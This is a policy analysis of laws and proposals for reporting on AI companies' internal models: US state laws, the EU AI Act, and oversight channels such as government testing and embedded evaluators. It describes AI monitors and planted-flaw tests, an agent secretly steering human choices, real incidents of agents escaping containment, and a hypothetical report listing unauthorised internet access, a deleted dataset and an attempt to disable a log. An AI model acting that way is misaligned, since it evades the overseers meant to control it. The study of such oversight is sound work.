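New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. Legislators then rewrote it to resemble SB 53 and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended text in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* uses the same definitions as SB 53 for a large developer, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident.

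The company would send its summaries to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. They are due every three months, as in California. The company can ask for a different schedule, but the office has to agree to it, whereas in California the company only has to inform the state. The office may also share the summaries with other government bodies.

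The deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours instead of 15 days. The 72 hours start once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait for a full investigation before reporting. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The office can also write rules that add reporting requirements. If the first summaries are uninformative, New York might be able to demand test results without passing another law. This power could eventually matter more than the faster deadline if the office has staff who know what to ask for.

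Unlike California's law, New York's applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The research model appears to be covered because staff in the New York office use it. If the company trained the model in another state and let only its San Francisco staff use it, the law would not cover that model, even if the company sold other models to New Yorkers. The law doesn't make clear whether a model "operates" in New York when an employee there sends requests to a data centre in Texas.

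Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its major owners and three people officials can contact, but it doesn't list the company's models. The office will publish the names of the companies that have filed, so the public will learn which companies the law covers but nothing about the research model. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day.

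The amended text also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts internal-use reports from public records requests if companies make them under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. In SB 53, both provisions refer to the same section. A court would probably treat the mismatch as a slip, since the law separately requires the office to restrict access to the reports. However, a journalist or campaign group could use it to argue for access to one.

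### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, often called SB 315, became law in July 2026 and copies most of these provisions. The company would send its summaries to the state's emergency management agency every three months or on another schedule. Incident reports are due within 72 hours and also go to the attorney general. Penalties match New York's, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

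The Illinois law doesn't require companies to publish a risk framework until 1 January 2028, but its clause on summaries names no date and so appears to apply from the start of 2027, when the law takes effect. During that first year, Illinois could receive summaries of assessments without a published framework that explains how the company carries them out. This should make little practical difference, because California already requires the same companies to publish a framework.

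Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits. From 2028, every large developer must hire an auditor once a year to check whether it has complied with the law's main requirements, including those on internal use. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must get access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report.

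The audit requirement will be the first time an American state makes a company have an outside auditor check its account of internal models. But the auditor checks whether the company complies with the law and its own framework, not whether a particular model is safe. A company whose framework requires only weak tests can pass by running them. The research model would have been out of use for at least six months by the time audits began, so an auditor might never examine it.

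### The European Union

The AI Act is harder to apply to the research model because it treats AI models and AI systems differently. A company "places on the market" a model or system when it first supplies it commercially in the EU. A company "puts into service" a system when it supplies the system for first use, either to a customer or "for own use".

Kwon and Casper think the words "for own use" cover internal deployment. The research model becomes part of a system once the company connects it to code, tools and computers. The company puts that system into service when its Dublin staff start using it. This argument would be much weaker if the company kept the system out of Dublin, because the Act concerns use within the EU.

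However, the Act's rules on advanced AI mostly apply to models, and it refers to placing models on the market, not putting them into service. Kwon and Casper address this with Recital 97, one of the introductory notes that courts use to interpret the Act. Under the recital, when a developer builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. On this reading, the Act covers most internal models in practical use.

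The same recital also supports the opposite conclusion. It says the rules for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Our example company could say that writing research code is such a process. A regulator could reply that the code is essential because the company needs it to build the models it sells. The answer may depend on the experiments, since code that trains next year's product is closer to "essential" than code for a study that doesn't contribute to a product.

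#### The research exemptions

The Act also has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) excludes systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system reaches the market or goes into service.

Kwon and Casper, following an earlier analysis by Matteo Pistillo, read Articles 2(6) and 2(8) narrowly. They think Article 2(6) covers systems such as a model that researchers build specifically to study AI safety, not one that speeds up commercial development. They think Article 2(8) stops applying once staff start relying on the system for their work, because the company has then put it into service. The company could answer that it has used the model only for research, and that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development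 or prototyping before they reach the market.

The company's argument from Article 2(6) is weak, because a model that helps to build products does not serve the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Its arguments from Recital 97 and from the definition of a model are stronger. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that the key boundaries are untested, so the company cannot be sure whether its arguments would succeed.

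#### What the company would report

If the Act covers the research model, most of the detailed requirements are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. Signatories must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Even if they never release the model, they must also report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, such as serious cybersecurity breaches and disruption to critical infrastructure. The code doesn't set a minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so it is more likely than the state laws to cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

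Maheshwari and colleagues say the code also requires developers to report to the AI Office on the risks of internal use, as California and New York do. But Kwon and Casper think regulators would mainly get a framework, which is a high-level description of the company's safety process. A detailed Model Report, with test results and a description of what the model can do, is due only when the company places the model on the market.

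Kwon and Casper's account is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97. If using the research model counts as placing it on the market, the company should also owe a Model Report. If it doesn't count, the code may not apply to the model. The AI Office could settle this with guidance, and a company that wanted to be sure of complying would write the full report.

The possible fines are much larger than in the United States. For general-purpose models, the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $2 billion in revenue, 3% is $60 million, or 60 times California's maximum for a single violation. The rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the fines became enforceable in August 2026.

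The table compares the duties that would apply to the research model.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The company assesses catastrophic risk from internal use | Same, if the model is partly in New York | Same as California | Disputed: using the model in a system within the EU |
| Report | Summary of the assessment | Summary of the assessment | Summary, and a yearly audit from 2028 | Safety framework, possibly a detailed Model Report |
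| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency | AI Office |
| Frequency | Every 3 months, or a schedule the company sets | Every 3 months, or a schedule the state accepts | Every 3 months, or another schedule | When the risks change materially |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Depends on the incident |
| Public access | None to summaries | Probably none to summaries | None to summaries, redacted audits | No automatic publication of full reports |
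| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

### Have the gaps in these laws closed?

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three reasons why internal models could escape oversight. It is often unclear whether a law covers these models, companies assess them at fixed moments although they change constantly, and regulators don't know what models exist inside a company. The amendments in New York and the new law in Illinois have reduced the third problem a little but have barely reduced the other two.

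#### Unclear scope

Kwon and Casper criticise California and New York for not defining "extensive" internal use. Both states require a company to describe how it reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", but the company could treat six months of daily use by 30 researchers as limited. Illinois copied the phrase in July without defining it.

The missing definition of "extensively" does not weaken the duty to send summaries, which covers any internal use. The word appears in the rules on what a framework must describe. The bigger weakness is that the summaries cover only the assessments a company makes. A company that assessed nothing would have nothing to summarise, although it would probably commit a separate violation by breaking its own framework.

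The revenue threshold also leaves out companies that sell little or nothing. Safe Superintelligence sells nothing, so it would not count as a large frontier developer in any of the three states unless a wealthy affiliate controlled it. It could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations and use it internally for years without ever owing a summary. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the fines in California and New York apply only to large frontier developers. A company that stopped selling its models and relied on investors' money would also stop counting as a large frontier developer after a year with revenue below $500 million.

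Lawmakers chose the threshold to spare small companies. It works well for those far from the frontier, but badly for a company that intends to keep all its models internal. California's Department of Technology must begin recommending updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027, and could propose a threshold based on spending on computing power instead.

#### Changes between reports

A model that changes every week can change a lot in the three months between summaries. If the length of task that AI can complete continues to double every four months, it will grow about 1.7-fold in that time, or eightfold between annual reports if a company chose that schedule. SB 53 doesn't set a maximum interval for a "reasonable" schedule.

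Kwon and Casper also object that the company decides when it has changed a model enough to require a new disclosure. If the research model gained access to more tools in February and learned the company's codebase in March, the company could call each change too small to matter. The state laws are even weaker for internal models than this criticism suggests, because the clause in question concerns public reports on deployed models, so no change to the research model would ever require a report.

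The EU comes closer to solving the problem because the Code of Practice ties new assessments to events, such as giving a model more tools or computing power. But the developer still judges whether a change has "materially undermined" its earlier case that the model was safe. A series of small changes could escape review under either approach.

#### What regulators don't know

California, New York and Illinois don't require companies to list their internal models, and a regulator can't ask about a model it has never heard of. Disclosure statements in New York and Illinois will at least identify the companies, but California still has to know which developers should be sending it summaries. That is easy with Anthropic and OpenAI but could be harder with a company that has no public product.

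Officials also have few ways to check what they receive. Kwon and Casper note that California and New York require summaries but not the underlying test data, and that neither law provides for independent verification. All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should deter outright lies. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a company can leave much out of a summary without saying anything false.

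Illinois's audits are the main improvement since January, because an auditor can compare a company's summaries with its internal records. But officials will see only the redacted audit report, so they will rely on the auditor's judgement about anything the company removed. California protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, and these reports may be the most likely way for the state to learn that a summary left something out.

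### The federal position

The federal government once had a broader rule. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the government about current and planned training runs above 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the resulting weights and how the models performed in safety tests. The duty began with training, so it would have covered the research model before any employee used it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it.

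The order was easy to revoke because it was not a statute. It would not have shown officials how a company's staff were using a particular model, but it would have given them an early sign that the model existed, which the state laws do not.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in September 2025, would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. The bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, but it defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could break the rules for years with a purely internal model and face no consequences. The Department would also have to know which companies to ask. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes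 first.

Companies have also made voluntary commitments to the White House, but these create no legal duty to report an internal model.

#### Could Washington override the states?

The state laws are the only binding American rules on internal models, so the dispute over whether federal law should override them (pre-emption) is important. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

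An executive order can't repeal a state law. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat state AI laws as pre-empted where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that the commission has no authority to do this (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). SB 53 remains binding for now, and the company in the example would be unwise to ignore it in the hope that a court will strike it down.

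Congress can override state laws. In June, a bipartisan House draft proposed pre-empting state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Internal-use summaries are a form of risk transparency, so the bill could have prevented states from demanding more detailed ones.

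Trahan changed direction on 19 November, when she published an outline for a federal law that would set a minimum standard and leave stricter state laws in force. Illinois could probably keep its audits under such a law. She has not released the full text, and a court might have to decide whether a state law that is stricter in some ways and weaker in others counts as more protective.

The technology industry wants a single national standard. Matt Schruers, who leads a trade group for technology companies, told a panel on 1 December that inconsistent state rules are costly, particularly for smaller businesses. This objection is weaker against the frontier AI laws than against state AI laws in general, because the three states use nearly identical wording and exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from the heaviest duties. Still, our example company would have to send much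 the same summary to three agencies every quarter, which adds paperwork without giving anyone more information.

At the same event, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, opposed a three-year ban on state AI rules. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If the length of task that AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow about 500-fold in that time. Such a ban makes sense only if federal regulators can update their own rules much more often than every three years.

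The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December. Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the new Congress, but Trump can veto what they pass. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November.

### Has anyone filed a report?

Under California's default schedule, every large developer should have sent at least three internal-use summaries by December 2026. The public has no official way to check, because SB 53 keeps the summaries confidential and doesn't require the state to publish how many it received or which companies filed them.

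The first official reports on SB 53 will not answer the question either. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' warnings. Neither report has to mention the internal-use summaries. If the incident report contains no cases, readers won't be able to tell whether there were no serious incidents or the definition was too narrow to include them.

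Enforcement should be easier to see, because the attorney general can seek a penalty only by suing, and a lawsuit would reveal that a company had failed to send a summary. But the Office of Emergency Services would first have to notice that the summary was missing, and a company on its own reporting schedule might not have one due yet.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows that at least one large developer assesses the risks of its internal models in detail. A summary for California could be based on such an assessment, but the report doesn't prove that Anthropic sent one. Even if Anthropic did, SB 53 gives California officials no right to see the full assessment.

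## What should companies report, and to whom?

The main proposals for narrowing the disclosure gap differ more on when frontier developers should report, and to whom, than on what they should report. In most of them, a developer would describe what a model can do and how the company keeps it under control. The deadline ranges from the day the company notices a new ability to the day it releases the model.

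### From first discovery to release

Dean Ball, a critic of California's vetoed AI safety bill, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who disagreed with him about the bill, jointly proposed four measures in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). First, a developer would tell the public when it first observed "a novel and major capability". It would not reveal how it reached the capability, and a government institute could make the announcement without naming the company. Second, developers would publish the goals and principles they train models to follow. Third, they would publish a redacted safety case, a structured argument that a model won't cause a catastrophe, but regulators would not have to approve it. Fourth, whistleblowers would get legal protection.

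This approach covers models that never reach the market, and it gives the public the most time to prepare. But each company defines what counts as a major capability in its own safety plan. In 2026, METR and Anthropic could not agree on whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for AI research, even though both had seen the data.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) sets a much later deadline. It proposes that the largest developers publish a general framework for managing severe risks, certify that they follow it, and publish a system card when they deploy a model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower laws would protect employees who report it. If deployment means release, as it does in California's law, a model used only inside the company would never need a card.

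Stix and colleagues want the card before internal use begins, as part of the fourth of their five recommendations. The first three concern the company's own conduct. The company would test a model for scheming, meaning the model's covert pursuit of its own goals, before employees could use it. It would write rules on who may use the model and for what. It would also set up a technical team to run the tests and a board of outside experts or government officials to decide whether internal use may begin.

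Under the fourth recommendation, selected government agencies and the staff who will use the model would receive the system card and the usage rules. The agencies could also see test results and a safety case if national security were at stake. The company and the government would also draw up an emergency plan for use if an incident undermined the safety case. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer secure energy supplies or protection against spies in return.

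Maheshwari and colleagues wrote the most detailed instructions on when to report. A developer would report on an internal system that poses a higher risk than any system it has released. The system might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have been trained in a way that makes its goals harder to check. A "helpful-only" version of a public model would count because it has fewer safeguards. The developer would have 14 days to submit a new safety case after a change or serious incident invalidated the old one. It would also report at least every three months, in case many small changes added up.

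The safety case would cover harm by the AI itself and by employees, and examine means, motive and opportunity for each. Maheshwari and colleagues expect arguments about means to weaken first, because the claim that a model isn't capable of causing harm becomes less believable with each new model.

Their trigger compares a developer's internal systems only with the ones it has released, so a developer that has already released a dangerous model could use an equally dangerous one internally without triggering a report.

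Claude Mythos Preview shows how much the deadline matters. Anthropic's staff could use an early version from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April. Officials would have had a system card by 24 February under Apollo's deadline, or a report by 10 March under a 14-day deadline. Anthropic's own proposal would have required a card only in April. Apollo's deadline seems feasible for at least a short card, because Anthropic already ran a 24-hour review before allowing internal use.

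### Reporting how much of the research AI does

A report on one model can miss a change in how the whole company works. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics to track how much AI research companies have automated and whether people can still oversee it. One of the simplest is:

capital share = spending on computing power ÷ total spending on AI research

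A company that spends $600 million on computing power and $400 million on everything else has a capital share of 60%. A rise to 80% could mean that AI is replacing researchers or that chips have become more expensive. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading several metrics together. For example, it would be especially worrying if AI played a larger part in high-stakes decisions while the number of defects in its work grew.

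They suggest that governments collect four of the metrics confidentially: capital share, AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, and how computing power is divided between activities.

Apollo's newest proposal, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), focuses on who checks the work and who makes the decisions. It argues that AI already does most of the hands-on work, so officials will soon learn little from measures such as AI's share of code. It calculates from Anthropic's figures that the company's main internal platform produces 50 to 100 million records of AI activity a week. AI monitors flag about 100,000 of these records, and people read about 50, or roughly one in every one to two million produced.

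That ratio doesn't show whether the system works, since good monitors might leave staff with little to read. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a back door in code, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the staff. American airport security runs a similar test by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays.

They would also have companies report how long it takes to stop a problem. In OpenAI's incident of 20 September, a monitor flagged the agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

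Companies would list the decisions that only people may make and report how often people reject bad proposals planted as a test. Without such tests, formal human approval may mean little. In a recent Anthropic trial, people chose the option their AI agent secretly favoured in 86% of cases.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and many academic co-authors urged policymakers to consider requiring companies to report standardised indicators to governments and outside auditors. Pistillo and colleagues say that in November, California's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state require companies to report how automated their research is. They want a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to write a common standard.

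The table compares when each proposal would require a report, and what each would reveal to whom.

| Proposal | Trigger | Content | Timing | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Kokotajlo | A major new capability | The fact that it exists, plus training goals and a safety case | When the developer first observes it | The public |
| Stix and colleagues | A decision to use a model internally | System card, usage rules, safety case | Before internal use | Staff who will use the model, selected government agencies |
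| Anthropic | Deployment | Risk framework, system card | At deployment | The public |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | An internal system riskier than any the developer has released | Safety case covering AI misbehaviour and insiders | Within 14 days, then at least quarterly | Regulators, with a redacted public summary |
| Chan and colleagues | None, since tracking is continuous | Up to 14 metrics of automation and oversight | Varies by metric | Governments and auditors for sensitive metrics |
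| Pistillo and colleagues | None, since tracking is continuous | Who reviews AI's work and who makes decisions | Not fixed | Government, possibly also the public |

### Three audiences

The same information can be useful to one reader, useless to another, and dangerous for a third to have. If a company learns that its model can explain a new way to make a biological weapon, biosecurity experts and officials need to know immediately, as Transformer argued in 2025. But publishing the details would mainly help attackers.

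Publication helps most when many people might spot a mistake. Transformer gives the example of a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users, a problem OpenAI's own tests missed. Published figures also let voters and journalists judge whether the government is doing enough. But readers can't question the company under oath or make it stop using a model.

A government agency can do more with the same report. It can warn a likely victim, prepare for an emergency and use whatever legal powers it has, but only if it has staff who understand the report.

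Reviewers who have promised secrecy can see material that a company would never publish and judge whether its summary is fair, but they have trouble talking about what they see. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR employee describes months when only a tiny group at METR could discuss everything companies had shared for one of its reports. In another exercise, a single employee had to hide his findings from his own manager for three weeks. METR also had to justify each question in advance, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints by asking, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

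The same METR employee would prefer a much more radical system. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, has proposed a deal between the United States and China that would let everyone see almost anything an AI researcher can see, except customer data and model weights. Its *AI 2040 transparency plan* considers who should see algorithmic secrets and current experiments, and how soon. Outsiders would no longer have to guess which questions to ask. But companies would lose very valuable trade secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China, so the employee expects governments to settle for something more limited.

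Companies should report most facts about an internal model to the government first, because it can keep them secret and act on them. The public should still learn that the model exists, roughly how capable it is and what has gone wrong. Otherwise a company and an agency could both ignore a problem without anyone else noticing.

### A sample report

The sample below applies these ideas to the first quarterly update from the hypothetical company with $2 billion in revenue, whose staff use an internal research model from January to June 2027. The company would have submitted a system card before internal use began. All the figures are invented.

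**Internal-use report: Research Model R, 1 January to 31 March 2027**

| | Full version, for government and reviewers (14 April) | Public version (14 July) |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Capabilities index: 172. Company's best public model: 167. Best public model from any developer: 169. Breaks into 9 of 20 simulated networks (company's best public model: 4). | About 5 points ahead of the company's best public model, and better at hacking. |
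| **Permitted uses** | 420 researchers may use it to write and run code for AI experiments. It may use up to 500 chip-hours per experiment without approval. It may not change monitoring software. | Writing and running code for AI experiments. |
| **Safeguards** | Monitors covered 98% of 12 million sessions and flagged 12,000. Staff read 600 of the flagged sessions. Of 200 planted flaws, monitors caught 150 and staff caught 20 more. Longest time from flag to fix: 9 hours. | Monitors covered nearly all use. 15% of planted flaws got through. |
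| **Incidents** | Four: two cases of unauthorised internet access, one deleted dataset, one attempt to turn off a log. One affected an outside organisation, which the company told the next day. | Four, one of which affected an outside organisation. |
| **Research done by AI** | AI led 22% of research tasks (previous quarter: 14%), including every task in 2 of 40 projects. People approve all large training runs. | AI led 20% to 25% of research tasks. |
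| **Release plans** | None. The model is expensive to run, and hacking tests are unfinished. Next review: 30 June. | None. |
| **Weakest point** | Staff may have recognised the planted flaws as a test, so more real flaws may get through. | Same as the full version. |

The five-point lead over the company's own public model equals about four months of progress at 15 points a year. The safeguards are less reassuring than the 98% coverage suggests, because monitors missed 50 of the 200 planted flaws and staff caught only 20 of those. The two fully AI-led projects matter too, because Pistillo and colleagues warn that a company-wide average can hide a line of research in which AI already does everything. A reader who saw only the 22% figure would assume that people were involved throughout.

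The last line follows Maheshwari and colleagues, who want companies to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions.

Reports like this could have helped in 2026. OpenAI's model posted results on GitHub in mid-May or earlier. If OpenAI had noticed at once and had been required to report it within 14 days, officials would have known by the end of May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. They could then have asked how OpenAI planned to contain its models in later tests. But reports wouldn't have revealed the Medicare breach in Australia any sooner, because a company can only report what it has noticed.

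### Would it help rivals or speed up the race?

Most of the sample would be of little use to a competitor. A rival would learn that a score of 172 is possible but not how to reach it. A breakdown of how the company uses its computing power would reveal more, because it would show which research the company was prioritizing, so the sample leaves it out. Officials could ask for it separately.

Delaying the public version protects the company further, but in this example, the figures would by 14 July describe events from three and a half to six and a half months earlier. Staff would also have stopped using the model two weeks before the public first read about it. It would be better to publish the model's existence and serious incidents promptly, once any security hole is closed, and to delay only the details that might help a rival.

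Governments could instead publish industry-wide averages, as Chan and colleagues suggest for some sensitive metrics. But with only a few frontier developers, an average can hide important differences from the public and still reveal too much to competitors. If AI led 10% of the research at one company, 20% at another and 60% at a third, the public would see an average of 30% and wouldn't know that AI led more than half of the research at one company. If there were only two companies, each could work out the other's exact figure from the average and its own.

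A report might also intensify the race by showing competitors how far behind they are. Partly for this reason, Stix and colleagues would give the public little more than an outline of a company's safety procedures. Ball and Kokotajlo suggested anonymous announcements, but these would not help much, because rivals could easily guess which company was responsible, and those that guessed wrong might race against the wrong opponent.

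But companies already announce their internal models' mathematical breakthroughs, so competitors hear about the successes anyway. The sample would also show them the failures, which might make them more cautious. Any agreement to slow down, such as the limits on log-perplexity that Pachocki proposed, would also need common measurements. There is no direct evidence on whether these benefits would outweigh the extra pressure to race, so there is a good reason to publish rounded figures instead of exact scores.

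### Would it attract thieves?

Acharya and Delaney write in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that internal models are already "a prime target for theft, misuse, and sabotage". They doubt that the industry's security could stop sophisticated attackers such as foreign governments. The public version of the sample would confirm that the company has an unusually good hacking model, though a capable spy agency would probably assume this anyway.

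A thief would find it much more valuable to know who can use the model and how the company monitors them. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend putting information about insider threats in a separate confidential annex, just as companies rarely publish the results when they hire hackers to test their security. They also raise the possibility that a misbehaving AI could read the reports. If the company published which planted flaws its monitors had missed, a later model might learn how to avoid detection.

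A report stays confidential only if its recipient can protect it. Our example company would have to send its full report to agencies in three states, and a thief would need to breach only the least secure one. Sending it to one well-protected federal agency would be safer, provided that agency could share urgent warnings with the states.

### Would it burden small firms or become boilerplate?

The company would need staff to run tests, investigate flags and classify thousands of research tasks. The cost would be minor for a company with $2 billion in revenue but could be serious for a start-up. Anthropic suggested exempting smaller developers, with possible thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. The spending threshold could cover a company that sells nothing, which the revenue thresholds in the state laws miss.

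*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws should apply to large developers instead of particular models or uses. This approach suits internal models because a company's duties would not depend on whether it had released anything.

Size thresholds work less well as AI becomes cheaper to build. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient every year, a $1 billion training run will cost about $110 million to reproduce two years later. A small firm could then build a model as dangerous as today's best without having to report on it. Legislators could lower the threshold over time or add a test of what the model can do, but with such a test, small firms would have to do at least some of the testing that the exemption was meant to spare them.

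Large companies may find the report easy to write because their lawyers could reduce it to vague warnings, like those in Anthropic's stock-market filing. Requiring figures makes this harder, as does a rule from Maheshwari and colleagues that a company must explain why it has left out any of the expected evidence. They would also let a company largely repeat its previous safety case if little had changed, which saves work but makes it easier to copy old text without checking it.

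Figures can mislead too. If next quarter the company planted flaws that were easier to find, its miss rate might fall from 15% to 5% without safety improving. A regulator could choose the flaws itself, but it would need experts to design them. The company might also avoid reporting by calling the model an unfinished experiment, although the quarterly deadline limits how long that excuse would work.

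Even good figures may not lead to action. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that none of the automation metrics Anthropic and OpenAI have published measures how well staff understand the work, and that neither company has proposed a level at which the figures would trigger limits. The sample has both problems, so it should add a test of whether researchers can explain what AI did in their projects and state the miss rate at which the company would suspend the model. Without that threshold, officials would learn that 15% of planted flaws got through but not whether the company considers that acceptable.

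## Can outsiders check what companies say?

Outsiders can check a good deal of what frontier developers say, but usually only when a developer gives them access. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators need information to oversee internal models but could get most of it only through oversight. The table lists five partial solutions to this circular problem.

| Channel | What it can reveal | What it misses | Who controls access | Who may publish |
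|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | A model's dangerous abilities, sometimes without safeguards | How staff use the model, and models the developer doesn't submit | The developer | The agency, which often doesn't |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal models, training data, monitoring records | Forbidden areas, and whatever a small team can't reach | The developer | The evaluator, usually after redactions |
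| Auditors under the White House Accord | Whether a company's controls work as intended | Whether those controls are strong enough | The developer | The accord doesn't say |
| Employees | Problems that never reach an official report | Other teams' work | The employee, who may risk dismissal or a lawsuit | Officials or journalists who hear from them |
| Chips and electricity | The possible size of a training run | What the model can do | Nobody, since much of the evidence is public | Anyone |

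### Government testing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models for abilities that could threaten national security. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before and after release, and the institute agreed to give them safety feedback, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Meta was not among the five companies. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

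Developers may give CAISI a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. CAISI can then measure abilities that a filter would hide from an ordinary customer.

Testing a model doesn't show how its developer uses it. CAISI might find that a model can break into a computer network but not learn how many of the developer's employees use the model, what permissions it has or how much it speeds up research. Testing before release also works best for models with a release date, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack never had one.

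The public sees little of this work, because most of CAISI's evaluations have led to no public report. CAISI did publish a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, but it could download those models without needing permission. Its aims can also change with the government. MeriTalk reports that CAISI renegotiated the 2024 agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work and also depends on developers' consent. In 2024 it tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the result with its American counterpart, SC Media reported. Later that year the two institutes published joint reports on an upgraded Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but only after both models were released. Involving a second government makes it harder for the first to hide a bad result. But if the two also share methods, they may miss the same problems.

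Investigators have more power than testers because they don't need the companies' consent. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide probe into AI companies. The commission can demand documents and testimony, although it normally keeps them confidential while it investigates. Its job is to find unfair or deceptive business practices, so it may never measure how capable an internal model is.

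### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Both have started, but Anthropic's terms are closer to the promise.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic began giving METR, an outside evaluator, access to its internal systems in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company computers, office space and about as much access to those systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, reports that they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. This work is separate from METR's earlier study of how fast Anthropic is progressing.

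The ban on architecture, the design of the neural network, could matter for safety. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, monitors that read the written reasoning would catch less. METR could test for this effect but might not know to look for it.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

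- **First tier:** evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- **Second tier:** they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.
- **Third tier:** they have employee-like access and similar publication rights. METR is in this tier.

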